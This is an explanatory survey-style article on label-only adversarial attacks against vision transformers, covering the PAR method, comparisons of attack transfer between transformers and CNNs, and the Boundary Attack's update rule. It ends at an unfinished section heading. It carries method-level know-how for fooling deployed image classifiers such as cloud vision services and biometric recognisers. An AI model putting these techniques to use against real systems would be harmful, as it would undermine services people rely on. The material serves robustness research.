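# Label-only attacks on vision transformers and the removal of adversarial noise patch by patch

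## Vision transformers, adversarial noise and attacks that see only a label

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Small changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the adversarial noise. Many methods for finding this noise need access to the classifier's internals. A decision-based attack, also known as a hard-label or label-only attack, needs only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker submits an image and uses the returned label to choose the next image.

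Researchers developed label-only attacks on convolutional networks (CNNs), long the standard design for image classifiers. On vision transformers (ViTs), a design from 2020, the same attacks often leave more noise in the image. *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposes an attack for ViTs, called PAR, that tries to remove the noise one square at a time.

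### How the two designs read an image

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A CNN slides small filters across this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three pixels by three, and its output at any point depends only on the pixels under it. The network uses the same weights at every position, so if an object moves left, the filter's response moves left with it. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so the area of the image that can influence a single output grows with depth.

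In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the sliding filters with a transformer, a design from language processing that they left almost unchanged. Their model, ViT, first cuts the image into fixed squares, here called model patches. An image of H by W pixels cut into squares P pixels wide yields N = HW/P² model patches, so a 224 by 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares yields 196, in a grid of 14 by 14. Using patches limits the computation, because a transformer compares every element of its input with every other. With 196 patches there are about 38,000 pairs, while 50,176 single pixels would make 2.5 billion.

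Each model patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. One more vector, the class token, joins the sequence without belonging to any patch. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base. In each layer, the model computes three shorter vectors, q, k and v, from every element. To update element i, it takes the dot product of qᵢ with each kⱼ and divides it by the square root of the number of values in each vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the update is the weighted sum of all the v vectors. Each ViT-Base layer performs this operation, called attention, twelve times in parallel, in units called heads. A small network then processes each element separately.

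After the last layer, the model computes the label from the class token alone. Noise in a corner of the image can therefore change the label only if attention carries its effect to the class token, either directly or through other patches.

The contrast with CNNs is partly one of degree. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathered information and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of it. Other heads gathered information from nearby, and the researchers suspect that these serve the same function as a CNN's early filters. Hybrid models run a CNN first and feed its output to a transformer. Shi and colleagues include several hybrids among their targets, so "transformer" in their results does not always mean a model without convolutions.

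### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies attacks by the information they use, a classification that still holds. An attacker with full access to the model can compute its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes with each input value. A single backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 rates.

An attacker without that access may train a surrogate, their own model for the same task, and attack it with full access in the hope that the resulting images also fool the target. This requires suitable training data, and a good guess about the target helps. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, methods that rely on a surrogate become much weaker when the surrogate and target have different architectures, such as a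 CNN and a transformer.

Some targets return scores, such as a probability for each class. The attacker can change the image slightly and check whether the correct class's score drops. With enough of these small score differences, the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically.

When an attacker sees only the label, almost any small change to the image does not change what they see. They learn something useful only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where one label changes to another.

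NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of a system, "black-box" for those with little or none, and "gray-box" for those in between. "Black-box" can therefore describe an attacker who sees the model's scores or one who sees only its labels, so a claim about "black-box attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, point to cloud vision services and biometric recognisers as real systems that often reveal only their final decision. Liu and colleagues add that some providers suppress the scores on purpose, because of privacy rules or the limits of mobile devices. In the best-known early demonstration, Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial models from the company Clarifai. This is slightly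 weaker evidence that label-only attacks are realistic than it seems, because Clarifai did return confidence scores and the researchers withheld them from the attack.

### The label-only problem and the price of a query

Let x be the original image, y its correct label and F the target model. Shi and colleagues state the attacker's problem as follows:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ over all x′ in S, subject to F(x′) ≠ y and |S| ≤ T

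S is the set of images that the attacker submits, and ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. T is the limit on queries, where each query submits one image and returns its label. The attacker's goal is to find, among at most T submitted images, the wrongly labeled one that is closest to the original.

The attack here is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must instead achieve F(x′) = t for a class t that the attacker has chosen beforehand, which is much harder. Other papers fix the permitted noise and measure how often an attack succeeds within it. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this, but limits the largest change to any single value instead of the L2 distance. Such success rates cannot be compared with the L2 figures of Shi and colleagues.

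An untargeted attacker learns from each query only whether the image is still misclassified, and must use those answers to find a direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers, and compared it with DeepFool, which uses gradients. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, a CNN, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, while the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes. The Boundary Attack's final noise was nearly as small, with a median squared change per value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool.

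The field now works with query budgets far below a million images, a number nobody expects to send to a guarded service. NIST calls the number of queries the main challenge for black-box attacks and says recent methods typically use fewer than 1,000. Yuan and colleagues test budgets from 500 to 5,000. Shi and colleagues mostly stop at 1,000 but run some attacks to 3,000.

When an attack runs until it stops improving, the final distance estimates how close the nearest wrong label is, but when it stops after 1,000 queries, the distance also depends on how fast the attack searches. If the noise left on a ViT is larger than the noise left on a CNN, the ViT's decision boundary may be farther away, the search may have progressed more slowly, or both.

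### What an L2 distance looks like

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is easier to interpret when divided by about 388, the square root of the number of values in the image (150,528). This gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per value. A few reference points help, two of them from *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021), which tested several attacks on both kinds of model.

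| L2 distance | Typical change per value, scale 0 to 1 | The same in steps of 0 to 255 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | 1 | 255 | An all-black image against an all-white one |
| 97 | 0.25 | 64 | Close to the median starting noise (96.25) on a small ViT in Shi and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.013 | 3.3 | The most noise that Benz and colleagues allow in one query-based attack |
| 0.47 | 0.0012 | 0.3 | A full-access attack on ViT-Base in Benz and colleagues |

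A distance of 97 looks like heavy static over the whole picture. At 5, most people would have trouble seeing the noise if it were spread evenly. An attacker who must submit ordinary image files could not achieve the distance in the last row, at least if the noise is even, because a change of a third of a step disappears when the values are rounded to whole numbers. Shi and colleagues round their images before every query for realism. They give the range of pixel values as 0 to 255, but their distances must refer to the scale from 0 to 1, because on the larger scale a starting noise of 96 would be only a quarter of a step per value.

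The distance does not show where the noise is. Packed into a single model patch of 768 values, a distance of 5 means a typical change of 0.18, or 46 steps, which would be a plainly visible blotch. The distance also does not fall in proportion to the area cleaned, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If noise of distance 97 is spread evenly over all 196 model patches, deleting it from half of them leaves a distance of about 69. To reach 5 by deletion alone, the attacker would have to clear everything except about half of one patch.

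### Patches and transfer, two overworked words

The literature uses "patch" for three different things. A model patch is one of the fixed squares into which a ViT divides its input. Its size is part of the model's design, and the number in a name such as ViT-B/16 gives the side length in pixels.

A search patch is a square from which PAR tries to remove noise. The attacker chooses its size, and Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the size of the model patches. On 224-pixel images, they start with search patches 56 pixels wide and repeatedly halve the width, down to a minimum of 7. None of these widths is a multiple of 16, the width of a model patch, so the edges of search patches often cut through model patches. A 56-pixel search patch, for example, spans three and a half model patches.

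The third sense is older than ViTs. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printed sticker that makes a classifier report a class the attacker has chosen, whatever else is in view. When one of these stickers was placed on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Such a sticker is meant to be visible and to work in any scene, whereas the noise in a label-only attack is made for one image and should be as faint as possible.

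*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defends ViTs against printed patches (stickers) by looking for the model patches that a sticker overlaps. It then scrambles the vectors of the most suspicious model patches, at least two or about 1% of the total. The method relies on the attack covering only a small region, 5% of the image or less, so its success against stickers is not evidence that it would protect against noise that starts out spread across the whole image.

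"Transfer" is similarly ambiguous. Transfer of examples means that altered images made on one model also fool another. Benz and colleagues made such images on ResNet-50 with full access, and ViT-Base misclassified 17.7% of them. ResNet-50 misclassified 31.7% of the images made on ViT-Base. Transfer of methods means that an attack procedure designed on one kind of model works just as well when the attacker runs it afresh on another kind. Benz and colleagues also tested this by running the Boundary Attack directly on each model, which left a distance of 3.98 on ViT-Base and 1.74 on ResNet-50.

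A basic label-only attack uses no surrogate and transfers no images from another model, so the poor transfer of adversarial examples from CNNs to ViTs does not by itself imply that such an attack will work poorly on a ViT.

Papers do not always distinguish between transferring a patch and transferring the method for making it. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that printed patches transfer from CNNs to ViTs, with success rates from 40% to almost 100% on four models. But its methods section describes adapting a patch-making procedure first built for CNN-based object detectors and running it on each ViT separately, so the procedure was transferred from CNNs to ViTs, rather than the patches. The only patch shown on a model other than its own was transferred from one ViT to another.

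## Why attacks built on convolutional networks may lose force on transformers

Researchers have often measured how poorly adversarial images made on CNNs transfer to ViTs. They have much less often measured how well a search method designed on CNNs works when it is run from scratch on a ViT, although only the latter measurement bears directly on a label-only attack.

### Images made on one model and shown to another

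Benz and colleagues made their altered images with I-FGSM, a full-access attack that repeats one simple move. At each step it computes the gradient of the surrogate's error L and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount α, up or down, whichever raises the error:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y))

Clipping keeps each value within 16 of the original on the scale from 0 to 255. The researchers ran seven steps on each surrogate and then tested the images on the other models.

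The adversarial images worked well within a family. Those made on ResNet-50 fooled the smaller ResNet-18 in 80.6% of cases, and those made on ViT-B/16 fooled the larger ViT-L/16 in 84.7%. The rates across families were much lower, at 17.7% for images made on ResNet-50 and tested on ViT-B/16, and 31.7% in the other direction. These rates include pictures that the target got wrong before they were altered, which made up 9.3% of the clean pictures for ViT-B/16 and 7.0% for ResNet-50. If those pictures stayed wrong, noise from ResNet-50 overturned only about 9% of ViT-B/16's correct answers, while noise from ViT-B/16 overturned about 27% of ResNet-50's, a gap of nearly three to one. The gap also depends on the choice of CNN. A version of ResNet-50 first trained on about a billion hashtagged images lost about 17% of its correct answers to the noise from ViT-B/16.

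*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reports the same imbalance for two attacks that don't use the model's gradient. Square Attack uses the model's scores, and RayS uses only its labels. Images made with these attacks to fool ViTs fooled CNNs more often than images made to fool CNNs fooled ViTs. The researchers suggest that such noise mostly disturbs local detail, to which ViTs are less sensitive.

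Surrogate attacks have improved a great deal since 2021, but they still transfer less well from CNNs to transformers than from transformers to CNNs. Every attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) transferred much worse from Inception-v3, a CNN, to ViT-B/16 than from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) re-ran many older attacks under one protocol in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, using 1,000 images and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up in *Latent Transfer Attack* to test a new method, LTA. The table gives success rates for images made on ResNet-50, with a nominal limit of 16/255 on the change to any value.

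| Attack | Source | On a plain ViT | On VGG-16, a CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Wang and colleagues | 7.5% | 36.5% |
| MI-FGSM, which accumulates gradients over steps | Wang and colleagues | 14.5% | 57.9% |
| GRA, a stronger gradient method | Wang and colleagues | 46.3% | 84.6% |
| BFA, the best rival of LTA on ViT-B/16 | Shaar and colleagues | 49.5% | 93.7% |
| LTA | Shaar and colleagues | 71.3% | 92.8% |

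I-FGSM was even weaker on the ViT than a single large step along the gradient, which succeeded 11.9% of the time. On ResNet-50, the surrogate, the repeated steps raised the success rate from 49.2% to 99.6%. The extra steps fit the noise more closely to the surrogate, which makes it less effective on other models.

LTA uses the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn the picture into a compact code. It changes this code rather than the pixels, and the decoder then turns the code back into a picture. Small changes to the code produce smooth changes to the picture. LTA also averages its gradient over random resizings and crops. It did better than BFA on the transformers but slightly worse on VGG-16.

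The 71.3% is too high for a direct comparison with other attacks, because LTA penalises changes beyond 16/255 but does not forbid them. The penalty is ten times the average excess. If every value in the picture exceeded the limit by 0.05, or about 13/255, the penalty would be 0.5, which a modest rise in the surrogate's error could outweigh. Attacks that clip their noise at exactly 16/255 face a stricter limit. Even so, the gap has clearly narrowed. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA fooled ViT-B/16 93.7% of the time, while no competing attack exceeded 38.8%. With ResNet-50, it fooled three other transformers (PiT, Visformer and Swin) more than 91% of the time. Much of the remaining resistance is therefore specific to the plain ViT.

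### Surrogate attacks tailored to ViTs

An attacker can also use a ViT as the surrogate, but CNN methods work poorly there, and several research groups attribute this to the gradient. Pay No Attention skips the attention step during backpropagation. PatchOut applies only a random selection of the noise patches at each step, so that the attack cannot depend on any one combination. Token gradient regularisation sets the most extreme gradients in each layer to zero.

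*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting the largest gradients throws away useful information. Its method, Adaptive Token Tuning, instead shrinks them by roughly half, adjusting the amount so that the spread of gradients changes smoothly from layer to layer. On most surrogates it also cuts the attention gradients in the deepest layers, where they are most specific to one model. Separately, the method drops more and more noise patches as the attack proceeds, but keeps those that matter most to the classification.

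With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and no patch dropping, the MI-FGSM attack fooled seven other transformers 49.9% of the time on average. Pay No Attention reached 62.8%, token gradient regularisation 69.8% and Adaptive Token Tuning 77.4%. On four ordinary CNNs, Adaptive Token Tuning averaged about 50% without patch dropping and 54.1% with it. Transferring an attack from a plain ViT to a CNN therefore also remains difficult, even for a method designed around attention.

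*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports a further improvement of 10.1% over Adaptive Token Tuning for attacks between transformers. Such success rates can't be compared reliably between papers, however. Token gradient regularisation, run from ViT-B/16 against the transformer CaiT-S/24, succeeds 56.2% of the time in this paper's tests and 85.0% in those by Ming and colleagues.

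### Searches run directly on a transformer

To test the search itself, Benz and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary, on 100 images for each model. They also tried Bandits, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient and assumes neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. They allowed Bandits 10,000 queries to fool the model within an L2 distance of 5.

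The comparison included a third design, MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into model patches as a ViT does but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. The table also gives the distance C&W achieved, a full-access attack that looks for the smallest L2 change. The last column divides the Boundary Attack's distance by C&W's.

| Model | Bandits: success | Bandits: average queries when successful | C&W: L2 distance | Boundary Attack: L2 distance | Ratio |
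|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1,307 | 0.468 | 3.98 | 8.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 2,558 | 0.459 | 7.41 | 16.1 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 41% | 1,748 | 0.375 | 1.97 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 98% | 861 | 0.302 | 1.47 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 743 | 0.371 | 1.74 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, billion-image pretraining | 85% | 893 | 0.380 | 1.85 | 4.9 |

The Boundary Attack left 2.3 times as much noise on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, but C&W, which has full access to the model, needed only 1.26 times as much. So the nearest wrong label is somewhat farther away on ViT-B/16, but most of the gap must come from a slower search. On ViT-L/16, the Boundary Attack stopped almost twice as far from the original image as on ViT-B/16, even though C&W found the boundary no farther away and DeepFool, another full-access attack, found it only 29% farther away.

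This reading has limits. A full-access attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and the C&W figures come from the full image set, whereas the Boundary Attack was run on only 100 images. In a sample that small, a few images that are hard to attack could raise the average considerably.

The score-based test also suggests that transformers are harder to attack, but the evidence is weaker. Bandits needed about 1.8 times as many queries on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. However, its success rate was higher on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50 with extra pretraining, and the hardest model for it was Mixer-B/16, on which the Boundary Attack had done well.

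A second label-only test comes from Aldahdooh and colleagues, who ran RayS with 2,000 queries and a limit of 8/255 per value on 1,000 images that every model had classified correctly. RayS succeeded least often on T2T-ViT-24, which gradually merges neighbouring patches before the main transformer begins. The researchers concluded that such hybrids were harder to attack than both plain ViTs and CNNs. If resistance came simply from the absence of local processing, the plain ViTs should have been the hardest to attack.

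In a 2026 test of score-based attacks, a ViT was not consistently harder to attack than a CNN. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, attacked Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries on the CNN and 102 on the ViT, but its average fell slightly, from 221 to 204. SimBA, a simpler random search, needed a median of 1,021 queries on the CNN and 690 on the ViT, though it also succeeded a little less often on the ViT.

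Krone and colleagues attribute the Square Attack result to the attack's starting pattern, which its designers tuned to CNNs before ViTs existed. That would fit a higher median with an unchanged average, because a good starting pattern fools a CNN almost at once on many images but helps little on the hard ones. The researchers did not test a different starting pattern, so their explanation is a conjecture. It is still the clearest example of how an attack could rely on an assumption about CNNs without using a surrogate.

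*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) shows that SimBA's success rate varied widely among CNNs. With 100 images per model and a perturbation limit of 8/255, SimBA fooled ViT-B/16 46% of the time, ResNet-50 43% of the time, and ResNet-18 and VGG-16 about 85% of the time. Transformers would therefore seem much harder to attack with SimBA if ViT-B/16 were compared only with ResNet-18, but not if it were compared only with ResNet-50. A version of Square Attack succeeded on every image for ViT-B/16 and on 81% for ResNet-50.

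### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that ViTs depend more than CNNs on the coarse structure of an image. An image's low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading and large shapes, while its high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Benz and colleagues found that filtering out the high frequencies reduced the accuracy of CNNs more than that of ViTs, whereas filtering out the low frequencies reduced the accuracy of ViTs the most.

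Aldahdooh and colleagues found that the noise from full-access attacks was concentrated in the low frequencies on a ResNet but spread over the whole range on ViTs. This seems to be the reverse of what Benz and colleagues found, but both findings can be true because Benz and colleagues analysed the parts of a clean picture that a model needs, not the noise. Another experiment by Aldahdooh and colleagues supports the idea that ViTs are sensitive to coarse noise. They attacked each model with full access at 4/255 and then compressed the altered images as JPEGs, which removes much of the fine detail. ResNet-50's error rate dropped to 27.9%, while ViT-B/16's stayed at 90.2%, so whatever had fooled the ViT survived compression.

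The success of LTA also fits this explanation. Its smooth noise made the largest gains on transformers, although its soft limit and random resizing may account for some of them. In a label-only search, a random step that changes each pixel independently spreads its energy over all frequencies. Most of that energy would fall where a ViT responds weakly, so each query would provide little information. Neither Benz and colleagues nor Aldahdooh and colleagues tested this by repeating a label-only search with smoother steps.

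Another explanation starts from shift invariance, which means that a CNN responds equally to a feature wherever it appears. Benz and colleagues built a task with only two training images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and the other with a horizontal stripe. They trained a small CNN, a fully connected network and a ViT on it, each with just under five million parameters. The C&W attack needed a distance of 12.6 to fool the CNN, 25.1 to fool the fully connected network and 27.8 to fool the ViT.

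The noise showed why this might happen. On the CNN, it consisted of stripes repeated across the picture, because a stripe anywhere counts as evidence for the other class. An attacker can therefore gather a little evidence from every part of a CNN's input. On the fully connected network, the noise was a single stripe in the centre. But two training images provide very little support for a claim about photographs, and the researchers themselves call the link vague.

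The division into model patches is visible in the noise. In the stripe task, the noise for the ViT was made of squares, and noise that the same researchers optimised to work on many photographs at once looked tiled on both ViTs and Mixers. There is no reason for noise made on a CNN to line up with this grid. But the grid alone cannot explain the slower search, because Mixer-B/16 has it too and the Boundary Attack left noise of only 1.97 on that model, close to the figures for ResNet-50. The same result counts against shift invariance as a full explanation, since a Mixer's fully connected layers across patches do not treat all positions alike.

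That leaves attention as the most obvious difference between the ViT and the Mixer, apart from pretraining. In surrogate attacks, attention gradients are one of several sources of poor transfer. When Ming and colleagues applied their corrections to the attention gradients alone, average success on other transformers rose from 49.9% to 70.4%. Correcting either of the other two groups of gradients alone raised it almost as much, to 68.8% and 67.8%. Some of each gain may come from patch dropping rather than the gradient corrections, because the starting figure of 49.9% is identical to that of MI-FGSM without patch dropping.

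A label-only attack never computes a gradient through the network, so a distorted gradient cannot mislead it. Attention could slow such an attack only by affecting the model's answers. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for this. It uses full-access attacks to compare CNNs with DeiT, a family of ViTs, and with transformers that use local attention or convolutions. With changes limited to 0.001 per value, DeiT-S still classified 53.7% of images correctly, against 38.8% for Swin-T, whose attention is local, and 35.0% for ResNet-50. Global attention was therefore associated with greater resistance. However, the RayS result for hybrids does not fit this pattern, and no experiment discussed here varies only the attention.

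### How much of the advantage belongs to the architecture

The models in these comparisons differ in training data as well as design. Benz and colleagues trained their main ViTs first on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of photographs, and then on ImageNet-1k, the smaller, standard thousand-class set. They trained the ordinary ResNets only on ImageNet-1k. Aldahdooh and colleagues also gave their plain ViTs this extra training data, but not their hybrids or CNNs. They cite two earlier studies that disagree about its importance: one found ViTs more robust when they had enough training data, and the other credited the architecture.

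Benz and colleagues also attacked ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k alone, which partly tests whether extra pretraining data explains the ViTs' robustness. Without that data, the C&W distance fell from 0.468 to 0.408 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.459 to 0.335 for ViT-L/16. The distance for ResNet-50 was 0.371, so the larger ViT was more robust than the CNN with the extra data and less robust without it. Pretraining does not explain everything, though, because a ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion images gained almost nothing, with a C&W distance of 0.380 and a Boundary Attack distance of 1.85. The Boundary Attack comparison includes only one version of each ViT, apparently the one with more data, so it cannot show whether the search would still be slow on ViTs if both kinds of model had equal training.

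How a model is trained matters even when the data are the same. DeiT is trained only on ImageNet-1k, but with heavy data augmentation, which means it sees many altered versions of each picture. This may partly explain its lead over ResNet-50. Training may also affect how well a model resists stickers. Cools and colleagues report attack success rates of 66.4% and 40.0% on two ViT-Base models with the same architecture but different training histories.

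Benz and colleagues add that the ranking can reverse when the noise is very small. With a limit of 0.1/255, a full-access attack called PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, had a success rate of 44.9% on the ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-1k and 41.1% on Mixer-L/16, but only 35.8% on ResNet-50. Most of this reversal arises because they counted pictures that the models had already mislabelled without any noise, which were 20.8% of the total for that ViT-L/16, 20.0% for Mixer-L/16 and 7.0% for ResNet-50. As a share of the pictures each model first got right, and assuming that the rest stayed wrong, the rates are about 30% for the ViT, 26% for the Mixer and 31% for ResNet-50, which makes the ViT and the CNN about equally robust and the Mixer slightly more so.

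Aldahdooh and colleagues found a reversal that is harder to dismiss, because they used only images that all the models had classified correctly. Under PGD at 1/255, their ResNets were more robust than ViT-B/16 and about as robust as ViT-L/16. ResNet-50 was also more robust than ViT-B/16 under a single gradient step of the same size. Their ResNet-50 had 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the one in Benz and colleagues, so the reversal may reflect a better training recipe for the CNN. Either way, their general conclusion that ViTs are more robust does not hold for every attack they ran.

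### Noise packed into a few patches

The strongest counterexample to a general ViT advantage comes from Patch-Fool, an attack that Fu and colleagues designed for the way a ViT reads its input. The attack has full access to the model. It adds up the attention each model patch receives in the fifth layer, over all heads and all other patches, and picks the patch with the highest total. It then optimises the noise in that patch for 250 steps, with no limit on its strength, to increase both the classification error and the attention the patch receives. For CNNs, the researchers chose the square where the gradient was largest.

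Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classified correctly. When the classification error was the only objective, one patch of optimised noise reduced robust accuracy to 6.25% on DeiT-S and 24.00% on ResNet-50. The ViT was clearly weaker in this comparison, although an ordinary full-access attack had shown the opposite. The larger pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had almost the same robust accuracy, at 22.12% and 22.64%. The position of the patch hardly mattered on the ViTs. DeiT-S still fell to 7.41% with a randomly chosen patch.

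Fu and colleagues then varied how tightly they packed the noise. They let the attack alter 0.5% of the picture's pixels, almost exactly the area of one model patch, and changed how many patches it could spread these pixels across.

| Patches available for the same number of altered pixels | DeiT-S: robust accuracy | ResNet-50: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 3.61% | 6.93% |
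| 16 | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| All 196 | 3.57% | 0.16% |

The ViT is weaker than the CNN when the noise fills one patch, but the CNN becomes the weaker of the two when the attack can spread the noise over more than about 16 patches. The strength of the noise also affects which model is weaker. With one altered patch and an L2 distance of 0.5, DeiT-S kept 67.2% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 49.8%. They were about level at a distance of 4, and at 6 the ViT had dropped to 9.7% while the CNN remained at 24.1%. The Boundary Attack, which was not restricted to a single patch, also left an L2 distance of 4 on ViT-B/16. The ViT can therefore look strong on one image and weak on another at the same distance.

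The direction of the noise explains why a ViT can keep the right label when random noise fills one of its patches, despite these results. Optimised noise changes a patch's 768 values in the combination that most favours a wrong label. Random noise points in an arbitrary direction, whose cosine with the harmful direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. If the model responded in proportion to the noise, random noise would have to be about 28 times as large to have the same effect. Matching optimised noise of distance 6 would then take a distance of about 166, but even turning a whole patch from black to white gives only 27.7. A real network does not respond in strict proportion to such large changes, so the calculation shows only the scale of the difference.

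Attention can widen the gap between the effects of optimised and random noise. If a head gives equal scores to all 197 elements of the sequence, each patch supplies about 0.5% of the weighted sum. Because softmax is exponential, raising one patch's score by 5.3 increases its share to about half. An attacker can optimise noise to cause such a rise, whereas random noise would cause it only by accident. Fu and colleagues saw a similar effect in DeiT-S, where the attention maps barely changed under weak noise spread over the picture but changed markedly under Patch-Fool. Capturing attention explains only part of the attack's success, though. On DeiT-B, optimising for classification error alone brought robust accuracy down to 22.12%, and adding the attention term lowered it only a little further, to 18.95%.

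A label-only attacker has no gradient to help find that harmful combination. The search usually starts from random noise, and a single patch can often hold such noise without affecting the label. In that case, the attacker can remove the noise from that patch and keep the misclassification.

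## How label-only attacks shrink the noise

Most label-only attacks start from a heavily distorted image that the model already gets wrong. They then shrink the noise across the whole image rather than one patch at a time, checking the label as they go. The Boundary Attack set this pattern, and later attacks mainly change how the attacker picks the next image to submit.

The problem is older than adversarial examples. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) point out in *SurFree* that researchers studying how to strip hidden watermarks from pictures faced it from 1997 onwards. They could query a detector that returned only yes or no, and they already searched for its boundary by repeated halving and estimated gradients there.

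### The Boundary Attack step by step

Brendel and colleagues begin by drawing every pixel value at random from the full range. If the model returns the correct label for the resulting image, they draw again. Later implementations often mix noise into the original image until the label changes, which gives a starting point closer to the original. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

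From then on, the attack repeats one move, which Shi and colleagues write as

x_new = x\* + δ · η/‖η‖₂ + ε · (x − x\*)/‖x − x\*‖₂, with η ~ N(0, I)

Here x is the original image, and x\* is the misclassified image with the least noise so far. The vector η holds an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each of the 150,528 values. Dividing η by its length leaves only its direction, and δ is the distance the attack moves in that direction. The last term points from x\* back to the original, and ε is the distance the attack moves along it.

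Brendel and colleagues set the lengths of both steps as fractions of the current L2 distance, so the steps shrink along with the noise. Shi and colleagues start with δ = 0.1 for the random step and ε = 0.003 for the step towards the original. If these are also fractions, the two steps are 9.7 and 0.29 long at a distance of 97.

With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the line back to the original. The attack therefore uses the random step to move the image around the original and look for a place where the wrong-label region extends closer to it. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step of 0.1 increases the distance by about 0.5%, while the inward step removes only 0.3%, so the noise would grow with every move. Brendel and colleagues prevent this by projecting the image back to its previous distance from the original before they move it inward, a correction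 the formula omits.

The attacker then submits the new image. If the label is still wrong, the new image replaces x\*. If the label is correct, the attacker discards the image and draws a new η.

The attack adjusts its step sizes during the search. It first submits the image after the sideways step alone. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of these images should still be misclassified. If the share is much lower, the boundary bends within the length of the step, so the attack reduces the sideways step size δ. If the share is about half or more, it increases δ. It adjusts the inward step size ε in the same way, based on how often the inward step succeeds, and the search has converged when ε approaches zero.

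This scheme suits long searches better than short ones. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) found that the success counts were too noisy to guide the step sizes in searches of fewer than 15,000 queries. They instead shrank both steps after each consecutive failure and restored them after a success.

Even a smooth run makes slow progress. If ε stayed at 0.003 and half of 1,000 moves succeeded, the noise would fall to 22% of its starting level. The sideways tests take extra queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries would leave more noise than this.

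### Why a step favours no region

Every entry of η has the same variance, so the sideways step changes every pixel value by the same amount on average, whether the pixel is in the sky or on the animal's face. At a distance of 97 and δ = 0.1, the typical change is 0.025, or about six steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The inward step multiplies the remaining noise at every pixel by 0.997.

A patch whose noise doesn't contribute to the misclassification therefore loses that noise no faster than a patch whose noise is essential. Reducing the noise in either patch to 5% of its original level takes about 1,000 successful inward steps. The attack also cannot keep a patch clean, because each sideways step adds new noise to the whole picture. With the numbers above, a single sideways step would add noise with an L2 distance of about 0.7 to a clean model patch.

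The model returns one label for the whole image, so a move that removes too much noise from one region fails as a whole. This is Shi and colleagues' main criticism of the Boundary Attack. They argue that the regions that tolerate the least noise removal cause most of the failures and hold back progress in the rest.

The steps the attack keeps are spread slightly less evenly across pixels than the steps it proposes, because it uses the model's answers to decide which to keep. Clipping pixel values to the valid range also removes about half of the random changes in pure black or white areas. Neither effect amounts to a search for regions where noise can be removed. Brunner and colleagues likewise describe the sideways step as disturbing all pixels nearly equally.

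### How six later attacks choose the next query

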